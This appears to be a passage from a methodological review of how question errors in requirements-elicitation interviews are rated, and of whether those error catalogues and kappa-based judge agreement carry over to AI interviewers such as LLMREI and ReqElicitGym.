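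In a requirements interview, this trade-off affects recall and precision. Offering the owner a list may raise recall by reminding her of something she needs, but it may lower precision if she accepts features because they sound reasonable. An interview with only closed questions can uncover only needs the interviewer has already thought of. "Do you want email confirmations?" would never have uncovered her rule about calling customers when a repair will cost over 40 euros more.

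### Answers from people who do not know

If a question assumes knowledge that a person lacks, the best outcome is that she says so, but surveys show that many people answer anyway. Around 1980, George Bishop and colleagues reported asking people in the Cincinnati area whether Congress should repeal the Public Affairs Act of 1975. About a third gave an opinion, although the act did not exist. Schuman and Presser got a similar result with a real but obscure bill on agricultural trade. About 30 per cent of people gave an opinion on it, but only about 10 per cent did when the question explicitly offered the option of having none.

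A "don't know" option can also matter on familiar subjects. In one of its 1974 experiments, the General Social Survey added this option to a question about how the courts treat criminals, which affected the answers. The survey generally confirmed the result in 1982.

Asking someone's opinion of the Public Affairs Act implies that the Act exists, so a cooperative person may guess from its name what it is about and answer on that basis. The answer may be a sincere opinion about public affairs, or about Congress, rather than a bluff, but nobody reading it can tell what the person had in mind.

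Ignorance is harder to notice in answers about preferences than in answers about facts. In one interview by Korn and colleagues' chatbot, a participant played the manager of three ski resorts. When the chatbot asked what existing software the new system would have to work with, the participant offered to check the names with the team. When it asked whether the resorts' data had to be synchronised almost in real time or could be updated periodically, the participant chose real time. Anyone can pick an option without knowing what it costs or what difference it would make on a busy Saturday.

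An interviewer who wrongly assumes knowledge can still limit the damage by adjusting to the customer's reply. A reviewer of the student interviews complained that analysts often assumed a technical background, for example by asking about the Oracle database system. Worse, they did not check that the customer understood their terms, even after she told them she had no technical background. Asking a business owner about Oracle once is a small mistake, but the analysts should have stopped assuming technical knowledge after her reply.

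### Four questions that are hard to classify

The definitions look clear on invented examples. Real questions are more awkward.

Bano and colleagues reasonably classed "Do you want some specific features on the website?" as vague. The customer can't tell what would count as a feature or how detailed to be. A rater who marked the question as closed would be right about its form but would miss this main problem. Most customers would treat it as an invitation to name features, so the closed form hardly limits the reply. The question also assumes that the solution involves a website, which may not have been settled by then.

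Another team asked the customer why she thought an online service system could be useful, which Bano and colleagues classed as a technical question. Under the definitions above, it is an open leading question because it assumes that she approves of the idea. Whether that assumption did any harm depends on who first proposed an online system, which the wording of the question doesn't show. Each team's brief described the customer's current process and her need for a new system. If the brief or the customer had already proposed an online system, asking why was a reasonable way to find out what she hoped to gain from it. If the idea was the team's own, they were steering her towards their solution.

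Korn and colleagues' chatbot asked a stakeholder about additional features, "such as appointment reminders, loyalty programs, or feedback collection". The stakeholder could type any reply, so the question is only loosely closed, but it suggests three answers and invites a yes to all of them. Korn and colleagues cite it as an example of high adaptation to the context because it introduced new ideas. They also note that suggestions like this sometimes influenced the direction of the conversation. Suggesting new ideas therefore improves the question's score for adaptation but also counts against it as a leading question.

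The fourth example is a whole type of question, the yes/no "preference-seeking" question, which Shen and colleagues treat as an ordinary part of interviewing. They also counted how many earlier turns each question depended on, where a turn is one person's uninterrupted speech. Preference-seeking questions depended on at least two, questions that confirm an answer mostly on one, and changes of topic on none. One researcher did this sorting, without a formal check on its reliability, but the result fits the idea that interviewers use preference-seeking questions to settle something the conversation has already raised. Someone who saw only the question could not tell whether it did this or introduced a preference that had not come up before.

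### When leading and closed questions are legitimate

An interviewer who sums up at the end has to ask something like "So you need online booking, a hold on expensive repairs, and a list of the day's jobs. Is that right?" This is a closed question that plainly favours yes. But ending without a summary is one of the most common errors in the error catalogue, so a scoring scheme that also counted every closed or leading question could penalise interviewers whether or not they summarised.

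Bano and colleagues value summaries because they often prompt the customer to clarify things. But customers may also acquiesce, because agreeing with a long summary takes less effort than correcting it. An interviewer can reduce this problem by asking which part is wrong and what is missing. Asking for confirmation is legitimate if everything in the summary came from the customer. If the interviewer has added a payment feature, for example, the customer may agree to something they never asked for.

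Closed questions are also useful late in an interview, to settle details. Once the shop owner has explained her 40-euro rule, the AI interviewer may need to know whether it also applies to regular customers. A yes or no is enough, and an open question ("How do you feel about regular customers?") would waste her time. Developers eventually need definite requirements, and she has already set the terms of the choice. Early in the interview, a closed question would have replaced her account of the business with the interviewer's guesses.

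Sometimes the person asks for suggestions. When the chatbot asked one participant to walk through a booking from the first page of the site, the participant was unsure and asked for help. The chatbot offered a scenario that began with a home page and went on to choosing a service. Refusing to suggest anything would have been unhelpful and might have ended the topic, but it is easy to accept a single detailed scenario without questioning any of it. The chatbot could have offered two scenarios that differed in an important way, such as whether customers choose a time themselves or wait for a call, and asked what was wrong with each. It could also have asked how customers book now, which the participant would have been better able to answer. The interviewer's notes should record that the details came from the chatbot.

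The position of a question can matter more than its wording. For example, an AI interviewer might ask, "Would you like customers to be able to pay online?"

- It asks this first, before the owner has said anything about payment. She says yes, and it moves on to the next feature.
- It asks after she has complained about repaired bicycles that nobody collects or pays for. She says yes, and it asks how paying online would help. She explains that she wants a deposit before she orders parts.
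- It asks at the end, to check a point from its notes. She says no, a deposit is enough.

A rater who counts closed questions would score all three the same. Only the first is clearly a fault, and even there a follow-up question might have repaired it. The second led to a requirement that her "yes" alone would not have revealed. The third corrected an error in the notes.

Counting faults by wording also misses some. "How long before the appointment should the reminder go out?" is open, short and clear, but it introduces a feature the interviewee may not have asked for. A badly worded question can also get a useful answer. One student team asked, "what do you think is the better performance", and its minutes record that the owner hoped customers could track their requests online. Bano and colleagues take the reply as a sign of poor understanding because it has nothing to do with performance,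 yet it describes something she wanted. The question deserves its bad mark, but the mark is a poor guide to what the team learned from it.

A better scoring rule would have the rater use more of the transcript to check whether the person had already raised the content of the question, whether she could easily disagree or say she didn't know, and whether the interviewer explored her answer before recording it as a requirement. This would take longer than marking questions one at a time, and raters might agree less often. Counting questions by their wording is easier to make reliable, but it measures something less important.

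### Which effects depend on who is asking

The argument for transfer assumes that these errors do the same harm when an AI asks the questions. None of the experiments described here compared a human interviewer with an AI, but several used no interviewer. Loftus and Palmer's students filled in questionnaires. Holmes and colleagues collected answers online, as did Wiechert and colleagues. The effects that Wiechert and colleagues found, at least, cannot have depended on a wish to please an interviewer in the room.

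Some effects should be much the same whether a person or a language model asks the questions. A list of features reminds the shop owner only of the features on it. If she does not know how many customers book at once, she cannot tell either interviewer.

Other effects depend on what the interviewee thinks the interviewer means. Holmes and colleagues argue that people often infer what a speaker wants to convey from the speaker's choice of words. In their last experiment, "smashed" had less influence on people who considered it far more severe than "contacted". They suggest that such people may disregard a word that clearly does not fit what they saw. So how much a suggestion influences someone depends partly on whether they think there is a good reason for it. An owner who believes that the AI knows thousands of booking systems may take "loyalty programs" as expert advice, while another may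 assume that it reads the same list to everybody and ignore the suggestion.

An AI interviewer could reduce or increase acquiescence. If people agree out of politeness, they may do so less with a machine, but if they agree to save effort, they may do so more with a text-based interviewer, because typing "yes" is much quicker than typing an explanation. Admitting ignorance may well be easier with an AI. Bano and colleagues warn that technical questions can intimidate a customer, and some people will find it less embarrassing to tell a chatbot than a person that they have never heard of a relational database.

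An AI interviewer also differs from the survey forms in these experiments because it can change its questions during an interview. Schaeffer and Presser, in a review of research on survey questions, observe that the question written on an interviewer's page may change in the exchange that produces an answer. An AI interviewer may have no fixed questions to begin with. It can explain a term, withdraw a suggestion or repeat it in every turn, so the same leading question may do little harm in one conversation and a lot in another.

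Researchers could separate these effects by giving all participants the same text-based interview, but telling half that a person is typing the questions and half that an AI is. If a list of features has the same effect in both groups but the effect of leading questions differs, the list works mainly as a reminder, and leading questions work partly through what people believe about the interviewer.

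## Applying an error catalogue to an AI interviewer

Korn and colleagues tested their interviewing chatbot, LLMREI, by having people rate it with a questionnaire that Ferrari and colleagues had used for student interviewers, and by counting the requirements it elicited. The chatbot ran on a version of GPT-4o from August 2024, several generations behind the models of late 2026, so the results are a poor guide to how well a current model interviews. But anyone scoring a newer AI interviewer with an error catalogue will have to make the same choices about which errors to rate, who rates them and what to compare the ratings with.

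### Two prompts and 33 interviews

Korn and colleagues compared two versions of the chatbot. LLMREI-short has the three-sentence prompt. LLMREI-long has a much longer one that describes the chatbot's role, guides it through the interview in five steps, and sets rules of conduct, such as adjusting the questions to the stakeholder's job and education. The researchers wrote the long prompt by trial and error, playing the stakeholder themselves, sorting the chatbot's errors into the categories of Bano and colleagues, and adding instructions to prevent those errors. They therefore tuned the long prompt to the same catalogue they later used to score it.

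A third approach failed. Korn and colleagues fine-tuned an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, by training it further on transcripts of 50 student interviews. The resulting chatbots gave incoherent replies and sometimes lost track of the interview's purpose. The version trained on only the ten best interviews did better than those trained on all 50, so the model may well have learned the students' mistakes.

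For the main test, students in two university courses played one of two clients. One client owned a hair and nail salon and wanted software for appointments and staff schedules. The other ran three ski resorts and wanted online booking and a system for managing the business. Each participant read a description of the role, answered the chatbot's questions in writing, and filled in the questionnaire, all in about half an hour. Each then received someone else's interview transcript to review.

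| | Long prompt | Short prompt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salon | 6 | 9 | 15 |
| Ski resorts | 11 | 7 | 18 |
| Total | 17 | 16 | 33 |

About two thirds of the long-prompt interviews were about ski resorts, compared with fewer than half of the short-prompt ones, so any difference between the prompts could partly be due to the mix of scenarios.

### Which errors the raters could mark

Korn and colleagues removed the questionnaire items they thought made no sense for a chatbot. These concerned human characteristics, such as an unclear voice, or external factors, such as teamwork and planning. The remaining items came from five of the seven categories: question formulation, question omission, order of interview, communication skills and customer interaction.

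Losing the item about the voice doesn't matter, but the category on analyst behaviour was also removed, and it contained errors that a chatbot can make, including a passive attitude and overconfidence. Early drafts of the short prompt produced a chatbot that, like an assistant, kept asking the user for input instead of leading the interview, which is why the final prompt includes an instruction to "bombard" the stakeholder with questions. The chatbot also showed overconfidence in one interview, when it quoted a price for the project without any basis.

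Removing items also does not account for errors specific to language models. Korn and colleagues warn that the categories, which were designed for human interviewers, may not fully capture such errors. During development, they had already found that the chatbot asked too many questions at once, an error not on the list. They changed the prompt to prevent this but did not add an item to the questionnaire.

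### What the error ratings showed

Raters marked each remaining item from 1 (strongly disagree that the interview contained the error) to 5 (strongly agree). Ratings of 1 or 2 made up 64.23 per cent of the total for the long prompt and 59.1 per cent for the short prompt. The other ratings include the neutral 3, so not all of them indicate an error.

Korn and colleagues report no significance test for the five-point difference. The long prompt did best on errors that its instructions address, such as overlong questions and missing summaries.

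Korn and colleagues' human baseline was 18 interviews from the course that Ferrari and colleagues taught, which students conducted after training on the error catalogue. The chatbot's ratings were similar to the students' overall, but better on asking about priorities among features and closing with a summary, and slightly better on communication skills. Korn and colleagues conclude that the chatbot makes about as many errors as a human interviewer, but the humans in this comparison were trained students, not working analysts.

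The two sets of ratings are also hard to compare. The students interviewed aloud over Skype, where hesitation and unclear speech count against an interviewer, while the chatbot typed fluent sentences. The ratings also came from different people, who knew whether they were judging a classmate or a piece of software. Raters who expect little of a chatbot may be easily impressed when it stays on topic.

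The ratings may also be unreliable. In the course that supplied the baseline, students' ratings agreed only loosely with a tutor's. Korn and colleagues do not report how closely their own raters agreed. They could have measured this, because participants rated their own interviews and then someone else's, which should have produced two ratings for many of the conversations.

Some of the errors may have been polite. When participants showed that they were short of time or losing interest, both versions of the chatbot ended the interview quickly, without giving a summary or asking who else to talk to. A rater who follows the questionnaire marks these omissions as two errors. An interviewer who insisted on a full summary in that situation would have scored better but might not have learned any more.

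### How many requirements the chatbot elicited

Korn and colleagues listed the requirements in each role description, 8 for the salon and 12 for the ski resorts. Two reviewers marked each requirement as fully elicited, partly elicited or not elicited, and discussed their results until they agreed.

The chatbot did better with the short prompt, but the difference was not significant. With the short prompt, it fully elicited 60.94 per cent of the requirements and partly elicited another 12.76 per cent, and the researchers report the total, 73.7 per cent, as their main result. It also elicited every requirement in at least one interview, whereas with the long prompt it never elicited two of the salon's eight. That could easily be chance, as there were only six salon interviews with the long prompt.

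The 73.7 per cent figure is generous because it counts a partly elicited requirement as a success. If the salon owner needs clients to be able to cancel up to a day in advance, but the interview establishes only that clients can cancel, a developer may build the wrong thing.

The reviewers also judged recall only from each interview's summary. If these were the chatbot's own closing summaries, the recall figure depends on how well the chatbot summarised as well as how well it asked questions. A requirement that the participant explained at length would count as missed if the summary left it out. An interview that ended in a hurry might have had no proper summary to judge.

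The study did not measure precision, so it did not penalize the chatbot for suggesting features that were not in the role description, even if the participant politely agreed to them.

It was also an easier test than a real interview. Participants had read their requirements a few minutes earlier, so the chatbot only had to get them to repeat what they had read, whereas the owner of the bicycle repair shop has no requirements sheet to recall. Korn and colleagues acknowledge that their participants had no real interest in the systems they were asking for.

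### Four types of question

To see whether the chatbot adapted to its interviewees, Korn and colleagues sorted all its questions into four types:

| Type | What it means | Short prompt | Long prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context-independent | A standard question that would suit almost any project | 27.3% | 28.3% |
| Parameterised | A standard question with a detail filled in, such as the project's name | 12.8% | 28.9% |
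| Context-deepening | A question that builds on the person's answers or the details of the scenario | 44.4% | 32.3% |
| Context-enhancing | A question that adds something nobody has mentioned | 15.3% | 10.4% |

A simple program with a list of templates could produce the context-independent and parameterised questions. The other two types, which need some understanding of the conversation, made up about 60 per cent of the questions with the short prompt and 43 per cent with the long one. The long prompt's detailed instructions evidently made the chatbot keep more closely to a script.

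Whether this is good depends on what the rater values. Korn and colleagues treat the context-enhancing type as the highest level of adaptation, but they also suggest that the long prompt's plainer questions may suit requirements elicitation better because they influence the answers less. The share of each type therefore describes interviewing style and is not a score. Two interviewers could also have identical shares even if one followed up on the most important point in each answer and the other on whatever came last.

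### Whether two raters find the same errors

Shen and colleagues tested how well GPT-4o and their analyst agreed on errors. Both checked the same 30 questions against 14 criteria, making 420 judgements each. The questions were a random sample from interviews about finding apartments, restaurants, hiking trails and clinics. The two raters agreed on 340 of the 420 judgements, or 81.0 per cent.

Shen and colleagues report only percentages, but their counts are enough to work out Cohen's kappa. The analyst found an error in 177 of the 420 cases and GPT-4o in 163. Together with the 340 agreements, these totals fix the whole table:

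| | GPT-4o: error | GPT-4o: no error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst: error | 130 | 47 | 177 |
| Analyst: no error | 33 | 210 | 243 |
| Total | 163 | 257 | 420 |

If the two had marked cases independently at these rates, they would both have found an error in 0.421 × 0.388, or 16.4 per cent of cases, and both found none in 0.579 × 0.612, or 35.4 per cent. Chance agreement is therefore 51.8 per cent, and

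κ = (0.810 − 0.518) / (1 − 0.518) ≈ 0.61

This kappa is only just above the usual threshold of 0.60 for substantial agreement. Elsewhere, Shen and colleagues give the number of errors that both raters found as 128 instead of 130, which would lower kappa to 0.59.

The pooled figure also hides large differences between criteria. The next table gives the counts from Shen and colleagues for each criterion, with kappa calculated the same way.

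| Criterion | Analyst (of 30) | GPT-4o (of 30) | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does not bring out unjustified assumptions | 19 | 25 | 66.7% | 0.19 |
| Does not consider alternatives | 30 | 28 | 93.3% | 0.00 |
| Lets an unclear statement pass | 20 | 16 | 60.0% | 0.18 |
| Lets a contradiction pass | 7 | 2 | 83.3% | 0.38 |
| Does not draw out tacit knowledge | 21 | 20 | 70.0% | 0.31 |
| Generic question | 7 | 10 | 90.0% | 0.76 |
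| Too long or complicated | 11 | 7 | 86.7% | 0.69 |
| Jargon | 7 | 1 | 80.0% | 0.20 |
| Needs technical knowledge | 5 | 1 | 86.7% | 0.29 |
| Does not suit the interviewee | 5 | 0 | 83.3% | 0.00 |
| Asks for a solution | 6 | 2 | 86.7% | 0.44 |
| Several kinds of requirement at once | 7 | 12 | 76.7% | 0.48 |
| Vague, with several meanings | 27 | 27 | 93.3% | 0.63 |
| Vague, with no reasonable meaning | 5 | 12 | 76.7% | 0.46 |

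Agreement on alternatives is high, at 93.3 per cent, but kappa is zero. The analyst found this error in all 30 questions and GPT-4o marked it in 28, so they would have agreed on 28 questions whichever two GPT-4o left unmarked. These 30 questions therefore can't show whether the raters would agree on a more varied set.

For jargon, the two raters agreed on 24 of the 30 questions (80 per cent), almost all of which neither had marked. Chance alone would have produced about 75 per cent agreement, so kappa is only 0.20.

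Only three of the 14 criteria have a kappa above 0.60. They cover whether a question is generic, is too long or has several meanings, which a rater can judge from the question itself. The five criteria on follow-up have kappas from 0 to 0.38. They require a rater to decide what the interviewer should have asked instead, and people can reasonably disagree about that. Each kappa is imprecise because there are only 30 questions, but the overall pattern makes sense.

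The pooled kappa of 0.61 is much higher than most of the separate ones because both raters marked some errors often and others seldom, and pooling counts this as agreement. If GPT-4o had marked each criterion as often as it did but had chosen the questions at random, it would still have agreed with the analyst on about 68 per cent of the judgements, and the pooled kappa would have been about 0.35. Calculating chance agreement separately for each criterion lowers the overall kappa to about 0.40. This figure is more relevant because an error score is meant to show which questions or interviewers are worse.

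The total number of errors is also unreliable, because two raters can give an interview the same score and still tell the interviewer to fix different things. The analyst and GPT-4o found similar numbers of errors per question on average (5.9 and 5.4), but GPT-4o found more than twice as many questions with no reasonable meaning as the analyst did, and hardly any jargon.

The totals are surprisingly high for interviewers who had taken two relevant courses and further training in elicitation. One reason is that a single question can hardly meet all the criteria. Suppose the bicycle shop owner says she phones customers when a repair turns out to be expensive, and the interviewer asks, "How expensive does it have to be?" That is a good question, and it leads to her 40-euro rule, but it doesn't consider alternatives to phoning or address her assumption that customers will answer. A rater who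 applies every criterion to every question will mark at least two errors here.

The results also depend on how Shen and colleagues instructed the model. They rephrased each criterion positively, because language models had trouble with negation, and wrote "interviewer" and "interviewee" in capitals, because GPT-4o kept confusing the two. They also added examples for four criteria on which it did badly (contradictions, technical questions, unsuitable questions and requests for solutions). Even with the examples, GPT-4o found only 5 errors of these four kinds, while the analyst found 23.

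Because there was only one analyst, we cannot tell from these data how much of the disagreement was due to GPT-4o. A second analyst might have disagreed with the first just as often. In that case, the criteria would be ambiguous, and a better model could not solve the problem.

### Questions written to avoid an error

Shen and colleagues also tested whether the criteria help a model ask better questions. They first gave GPT-4o the conversation leading up to each of 20 points in the interviews and had it write the next question without the criteria. One group of 64 people rated GPT-4o's questions for relevance, clarity and how informative an answer they would encourage. Another 64 rated the questions the interviewers had actually asked. GPT-4o's average ratings were slightly higher on all three scales, but none of the differences was significant.

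They then took the 128 cases in which the analyst and GPT-4o had found the same error in an interviewer's question. Each wrote a replacement question meant to avoid the error, and people recruited online chose the better one without knowing who had written it. The recruits preferred GPT-4o's question in 87 of the 128 pairs (68.0 per cent). They also rated its questions higher for relevance (4.4 against 3.5 on a five-point scale), clarity (4.5 against 3.9) and informativeness (4.1 against 3.6).

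Shen and colleagues also estimate that GPT-4o will write the better question 93.5 per cent of the time. This seems to be a slip, because the formula they print, 2.662 / (1 + 2.662), comes to 72.7 per cent, which is much closer to the 68 per cent they observed.

The result supports the idea that a model can use an error description to write a better question, but only for a few errors. Five criteria account for about three quarters of the cases: alternatives, questions with several meanings, unjustified assumptions, tacit knowledge and unclear statements. Jargon and technical knowledge each contributed one case, and unsuitable questions contributed none. Each pair had only one judge, an internet user rather than an interviewing expert. The experiment did not include questions that GPT-4o wrote without the error description, so it cannot separate the benefit of the description from GPT-4o's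 general fluency. The human competitor in the earlier comparison was an interviewer thinking on their feet, whereas here it was an analyst working through a long list of corrections, who the researchers note may have been tired.

In a smaller side study, they told GPT-4o to avoid all 14 errors at once and then had it check its own questions. It found an error in 66 of the 420 checks and judged only 1 of the 30 questions free of all 14. It failed most often at considering alternatives, which it managed in only 26.7 per cent of its questions, and at keeping to one kind of requirement. These two aims conflict, since a question that brings in an alternative easily becomes a question about two things.

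GPT-4o gave its own questions perfect marks on four criteria: jargon, technical knowledge, suitability for the interviewee and requests for solutions. On these criteria, it had marked only 4 errors in the human interviewers' questions, while the analyst marked 23. Its own questions may have been free of jargon, but its scores cannot establish that, because it found only one of the seven cases of jargon that the analyst marked. An AI interviewer scored by the model it runs on is likely to look best on the errors that the model fails to detect.

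### Newer models as interviewers and judges

Researchers working with newer models have mostly stopped using the full questionnaire. Jin and colleagues object that ratings made after an interview are subjective and don't track what the interviewer learns from one turn to the next. *From Chat to Interview* scores its AI interviewer by the share of hidden requirements it uncovers and by how early it asks the questions that uncover them. Other researchers still count particular errors, but use a model to do it.

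Singhal and colleagues turned their rules for interview scripts into a score out of 100. GPT-5.4 mini checks every question and topic against nine rules, and the score is the average compliance. One of the researchers also scored 15 scripts by hand, and the mean kappa between the researcher and the model was 0.68. Scripts written by GPT-5 mini averaged 92.8, compared with 74.8 for scripts by students who had taken a short training course.

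| Rule | AI scripts | Student scripts |
|---|---|---|
| More than one question per topic, at least five topics | 85.4 | 10.8 |
| Opens with a question that suits any project | 100.0 | 68.2 |
| One question per turn | 90.6 | 74.4 |
| Open questions | 85.9 | 72.6 |
| Topics in a sensible order | 78.4 | 90.9 |

These five rules show the most informative differences. The rule on length accounts for almost half of the 18-point gap. The students wrote about as many questions as the model but divided them among twice as many topics, so most of their topics had only one question. Without this rule, the averages would be 93.7 for the model and 82.8 for the students. The model had the rules in its prompt, while the students had learned them in class, yet the model did worse on topic order. Singhal and colleagues caution that a script can have all the desirable properties even if some of its questions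 don't elicit a new requirement.

*InterviewPlayground* (Ivey, Liang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to scoring interviews by an up-to-date AI interviewer. Ivey, Liang and colleagues ran five published AI interviewers on GPT-5.4 mini and had them interview 450 people about weight management, Asian American identity and politics, or the use of AI at work. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a model from another company, read the transcripts ten turns at a time and marked whether each of the interviewer's turns was leading and whether it was unclear. These measures come from research on qualitative interviewing, not from the requirements engineering catalogues, which may be why they include leading questions.

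Three people with experience in qualitative research marked 100 excerpts in the same way, half of them from interviews with simulated participants. Ivey and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is read much like kappa but can handle more than two raters:

| | Among the three people | Between the model and the people's median |
|---|---|---|
| Leading questions | 0.68 | 0.70 |
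| Unclear questions | 0.62 | 0.60 |

The study by Shen and colleagues lacked this comparison. The model disagreed with people about as much as they disagreed with one another, so most of the remaining disagreement probably comes from the task. The comparison slightly favors the model, because the median of three raters is steadier than any one of them. People can identify leading questions with moderate reliability when given a definition and some of the surrounding conversation, and a 2026 model can do it about as well.

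Ivey and colleagues offer these counts as descriptions of what an interviewer does rather than as error scores, and point out that some styles of interviewing use leading questions deliberately. In the interviews that participants liked least, they found that the most common failure was repeatedly asking the same question. One participant protested at being asked a question for the sixth time. Neither count would detect this, since a repeated question can still be clear and neutral. The 2019 questionnaire includes a statement about repeated questions, so on this point the older catalogue suits an AI interviewer better than the newer measures do.

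Such results depend more on the judge in some tasks than in others. In *What Makes a Good Response?*, Ivey, Field and Xiao (2026) had models judge the interviewees' answers. GPT-5.4 reached an average alpha of 0.74 with human raters, which fell only slightly, to 0.71 and 0.67, when the researchers reworded its prompts. But in *InsideOut* (2025), where the task was to decide whether an interviewer spoke like an outsider to the interviewee's culture, even two experts reached a kappa of only about 0.60. Agreement between the experts and the model o4-mini was 0.53, while one small open model scored 0.09 and another scored −0.16, which is worse than chance. Readers therefore need to know which model rated the interviews and how well it agreed with people on the particular error being scored.

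Moderate agreement on single questions may be good enough for comparing interviewers, as long as the judge's mistakes are random. Over 30 interviews, wrongly marked questions and overlooked ones will partly cancel out. A judge that misses half of each interviewer's jargon will still usually rank two interviewers correctly. The ranking fails when the judge misses a larger share of one interviewer's errors than of the other's, and more transcripts do not fix this. This could happen if a model judges questions written by itself or a closely related model, as in the side study by Shen and colleagues and in the script scores of Singhal and colleagues. Using a judge from a different company, as Ivey and colleagues did, reduces the risk. A more direct check is to have people mark a sample of each interviewer's transcripts and calculate what share of each type of error the model missed for each interviewer.

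## Whether fewer errors mean better elicitation

Even perfectly reliable error ratings could be a poor guide to what an interviewer learned. In the second part of their 2019 study, Bano and colleagues could check their ratings against the mark each student team got for its final requirements specification, the document that sets out what the system should do.

### Nine teams and their marks

In this part, 34 new teams each held three interviews in three weeks. Bano and colleagues selected three teams with the highest marks, three with average marks and three with the lowest. They randomly assigned two of three reviewers to each of the nine teams' 27 recordings, and each reviewer filled in the error questionnaire independently. The reviewers did not know which team they were hearing or which of its three interviews it was. Bano and colleagues found no significant or clear correlation between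 the ratings and the marks.

Nine teams are too few to rule out a useful relationship. With nine pairs of values, a correlation has to exceed about 0.67 to be significant at the usual 5 per cent level. Picking the best and worst teams makes a relationship easier to detect because it spreads out the marks. If the marks of all 34 teams followed a bell curve, a correlation of 0.5 among them would rise to roughly 0.64 in a sample picked this way. Even then, the result would fall short of significance about half the time.

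Noise in the ratings and the marks makes a real relationship look weaker:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of ratings × reliability of marks)

Reliability here is the share of the variation in a score that reflects real differences. If reliability were 0.6 for the ratings and 0.7 for the marks, a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as 0.32.

The marks also depended on many things besides the interviews, such as how well a team could write. A team could also recover from a bad start, because its teachers had told it to look for ambiguous answers in its minutes and ask about them in the next interview.

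The questionnaire was also a poor fit for the later interviews, since it came from first meetings with a sponsor. Teams left out more of the expected questions by their third interview. Bano and colleagues suggest that some teams had already asked one stakeholder about goals and success criteria and did not think to ask the next. Leaving out those questions is a real error, because stakeholders can have different goals. But a team that skips the existing business process in its third interview may simply know it by then. A reviewer can't allow for this without knowing which interview it is.

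The result still counts against using the score as a proxy for quality. A correlation of 0.8 across all the teams would have been about 0.9 in this sample and hard to miss. Because the ratings are noisy, it is still reasonable to believe that errors matter. But the noise doesn't justify using the score, since anyone who ranks AI interviewers with the questionnaire will be using equally noisy ratings.

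However, Bano and colleagues saw a pattern in the first cohort's minutes, where teams that asked bad questions or left out important ones also recorded a poorer understanding. The researchers already knew which errors each team had made when they read the minutes, so they may have found what they expected. For omitted questions, they checked that the minutes did not contain those questions either, which confirms the omission but does not show that the team missed a requirement. They also mention a few teams whose interviews were reasonable but whose minutes were poor, and point out that an analyst has to listen and record accurately as well as ask the right questions.

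### Experiments that measured what users reported

Experiments that compare ways of questioning give better evidence about cause. Some test prompts, which are ready-made questions that an analyst can use on any project. Substantive prompts ask for a kind of requirement, such as goals or data. Procedural prompts help people think, for example by countering overconfidence or the habit of mentioning only what comes to mind first. Bano and colleagues cite an experiment by Pitts and Browne in which procedural prompts led to more successful interviews than ordinary who-what-when questions. In *An Empirical Investigation of User Requirements Elicitation*, Browne and Rogich (2001) got more requirements from users with a new set of prompts than with two others.

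In *A Theoretically Grounded Approach to Assist Memory Recall During Information Requirements Determination*, Moody, Blanton and Cheney (1998) borrowed the cognitive interview from police work, where it helps witnesses remember by having them mentally return to the scene. The technique produced broader and deeper recall than a standard interview. An analyst using it might ask the owner of the bicycle repair shop to picture last Saturday morning and describe what happened from the moment she unlocked the door.

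These experiments show that questioning technique affects how much people report, but they compared techniques and did not count errors. "Who books the repairs?" is a good question by the catalogues' standards, so two interviews could get the same error score and still differ considerably in what they elicit.

Appan and Browne (2012) tested a behaviour closer to an error, giving people false information, which also distorts eyewitness reports. Users gave less accurate requirements after an analyst had introduced false information, and the loss of accuracy was greater in interviews than in surveys. This is the clearest evidence that an analyst's behaviour can make requirements worse, but the 2019 questionnaire covers this behaviour only through its loosely worded statement about influencing the customer. The experiment also does not show what happens when an AI asks the questions, because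 a text chat with an AI is a conversation, as an interview is, but involves no other person, like a survey.

Questions without errors can also harm elicitation. Appan and Browne (2010) found retrieval-induced forgetting among people giving requirements. Recalling some things made related ones harder to recall, both in the short term and over a longer period. An AI interviewer that asks ten good questions about booking confirmations might therefore make it harder for the shop owner to remember that she also needs to tell customers when a spare part is late, even though a rater would find no error in any of the questions.

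Other researchers have measured what makes one analyst better than another. In *Effect of Domain Knowledge on Elicitation Effectiveness*, Aranda, Dieste and Juristo had postgraduate students hold an open interview and immediately write up what they had learned. Far fewer things besides the interview affect such a write-up than affect a specification written by a team after three interviews. The topics varied in how familiar they were to the students, because knowledge of the client's field could help or hurt. Bano and colleagues explain that it can help an analyst prepare better questions but also convince her that she knows the answers better than the customer. Language models contain some information about almost every trade, so using one as an interviewer may carry the same risk.

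Aranda, Dieste and colleagues, in *Effect of Requirements Analyst Experience on Elicitation Effectiveness*, used a similar task in 12 quasi-experiments, which compare people who already differ rather than randomly assigned groups. They counted the concepts, rules and processes that each of 124 people elicited correctly. Interviewing experience helped, software development experience made no difference, and professional experience had a moderate negative effect. The benefit of interviewing experience fits the idea that practice removes errors, but the study did not score errors, and Aranda and colleagues conclude that experience does not explain all the differences between analysts.

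The first premise of the argument for transfer therefore has support for particular behaviours, above all giving people false details, but very little for the total score.

### Counting hidden requirements instead of errors

Jin and colleagues avoid the problem in ReqElicitGym by scoring results directly. They took 101 website projects from a coding benchmark and had annotators write two descriptions of each, a complete specification and a vague opening request. Anything in the specification that the request left out or left unclear became a hidden requirement. These 632 requirements, about six per website, fall into three categories: interaction (how people use the site), content (what information it shows) and style (its layout and look).

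An interview runs as follows:

1. The simulated user makes the vague request.
2. The AI interviewer asks one question or ends the interview.
3. A second language model, the judge, decides whether the question targets a hidden requirement that is still undiscovered.
4. If it does, the simulated user reveals the requirement. If not, the simulated user politely replies that it doesn't care about that.
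5. The interviewer asks again, up to a limit of 20 turns.

The main metric is the implicit requirements elicitation ratio, which is recall, the number of hidden requirements found divided by the total. The effective strategy ratio is the share of turns of a given type that uncovered at least one hidden requirement. Jin and colleagues calculate it separately for clarifying questions, which are about something already mentioned, and probing questions, which are about something new.

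The turn-discounted key question rate (TKQR) rewards early finds. Each successful question on turn *i* earns 1 / log₂(*i* + 1) points, so a find is worth 1.00 on the first turn, 0.63 on the second, 0.50 on the third and 0.43 on the fourth. The total is then divided by the points of an ideal interviewer who finds something on every turn until nothing is left. Take a website with four hidden requirements and an interviewer that asks five questions, of which the first and fourth succeed:

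TKQR = (1.00 + 0.43) / (1.00 + 0.63 + 0.50 + 0.43) ≈ 0.56

Recall is 0.50. If the interviewer had stopped after its first question, recall would have been 0.25, but the TKQR would have been a perfect 1.00 because the ideal interviewer would also have had only one turn. Like a plain error count, the TKQR can favor an interviewer that stops early, so it is only useful alongside recall.

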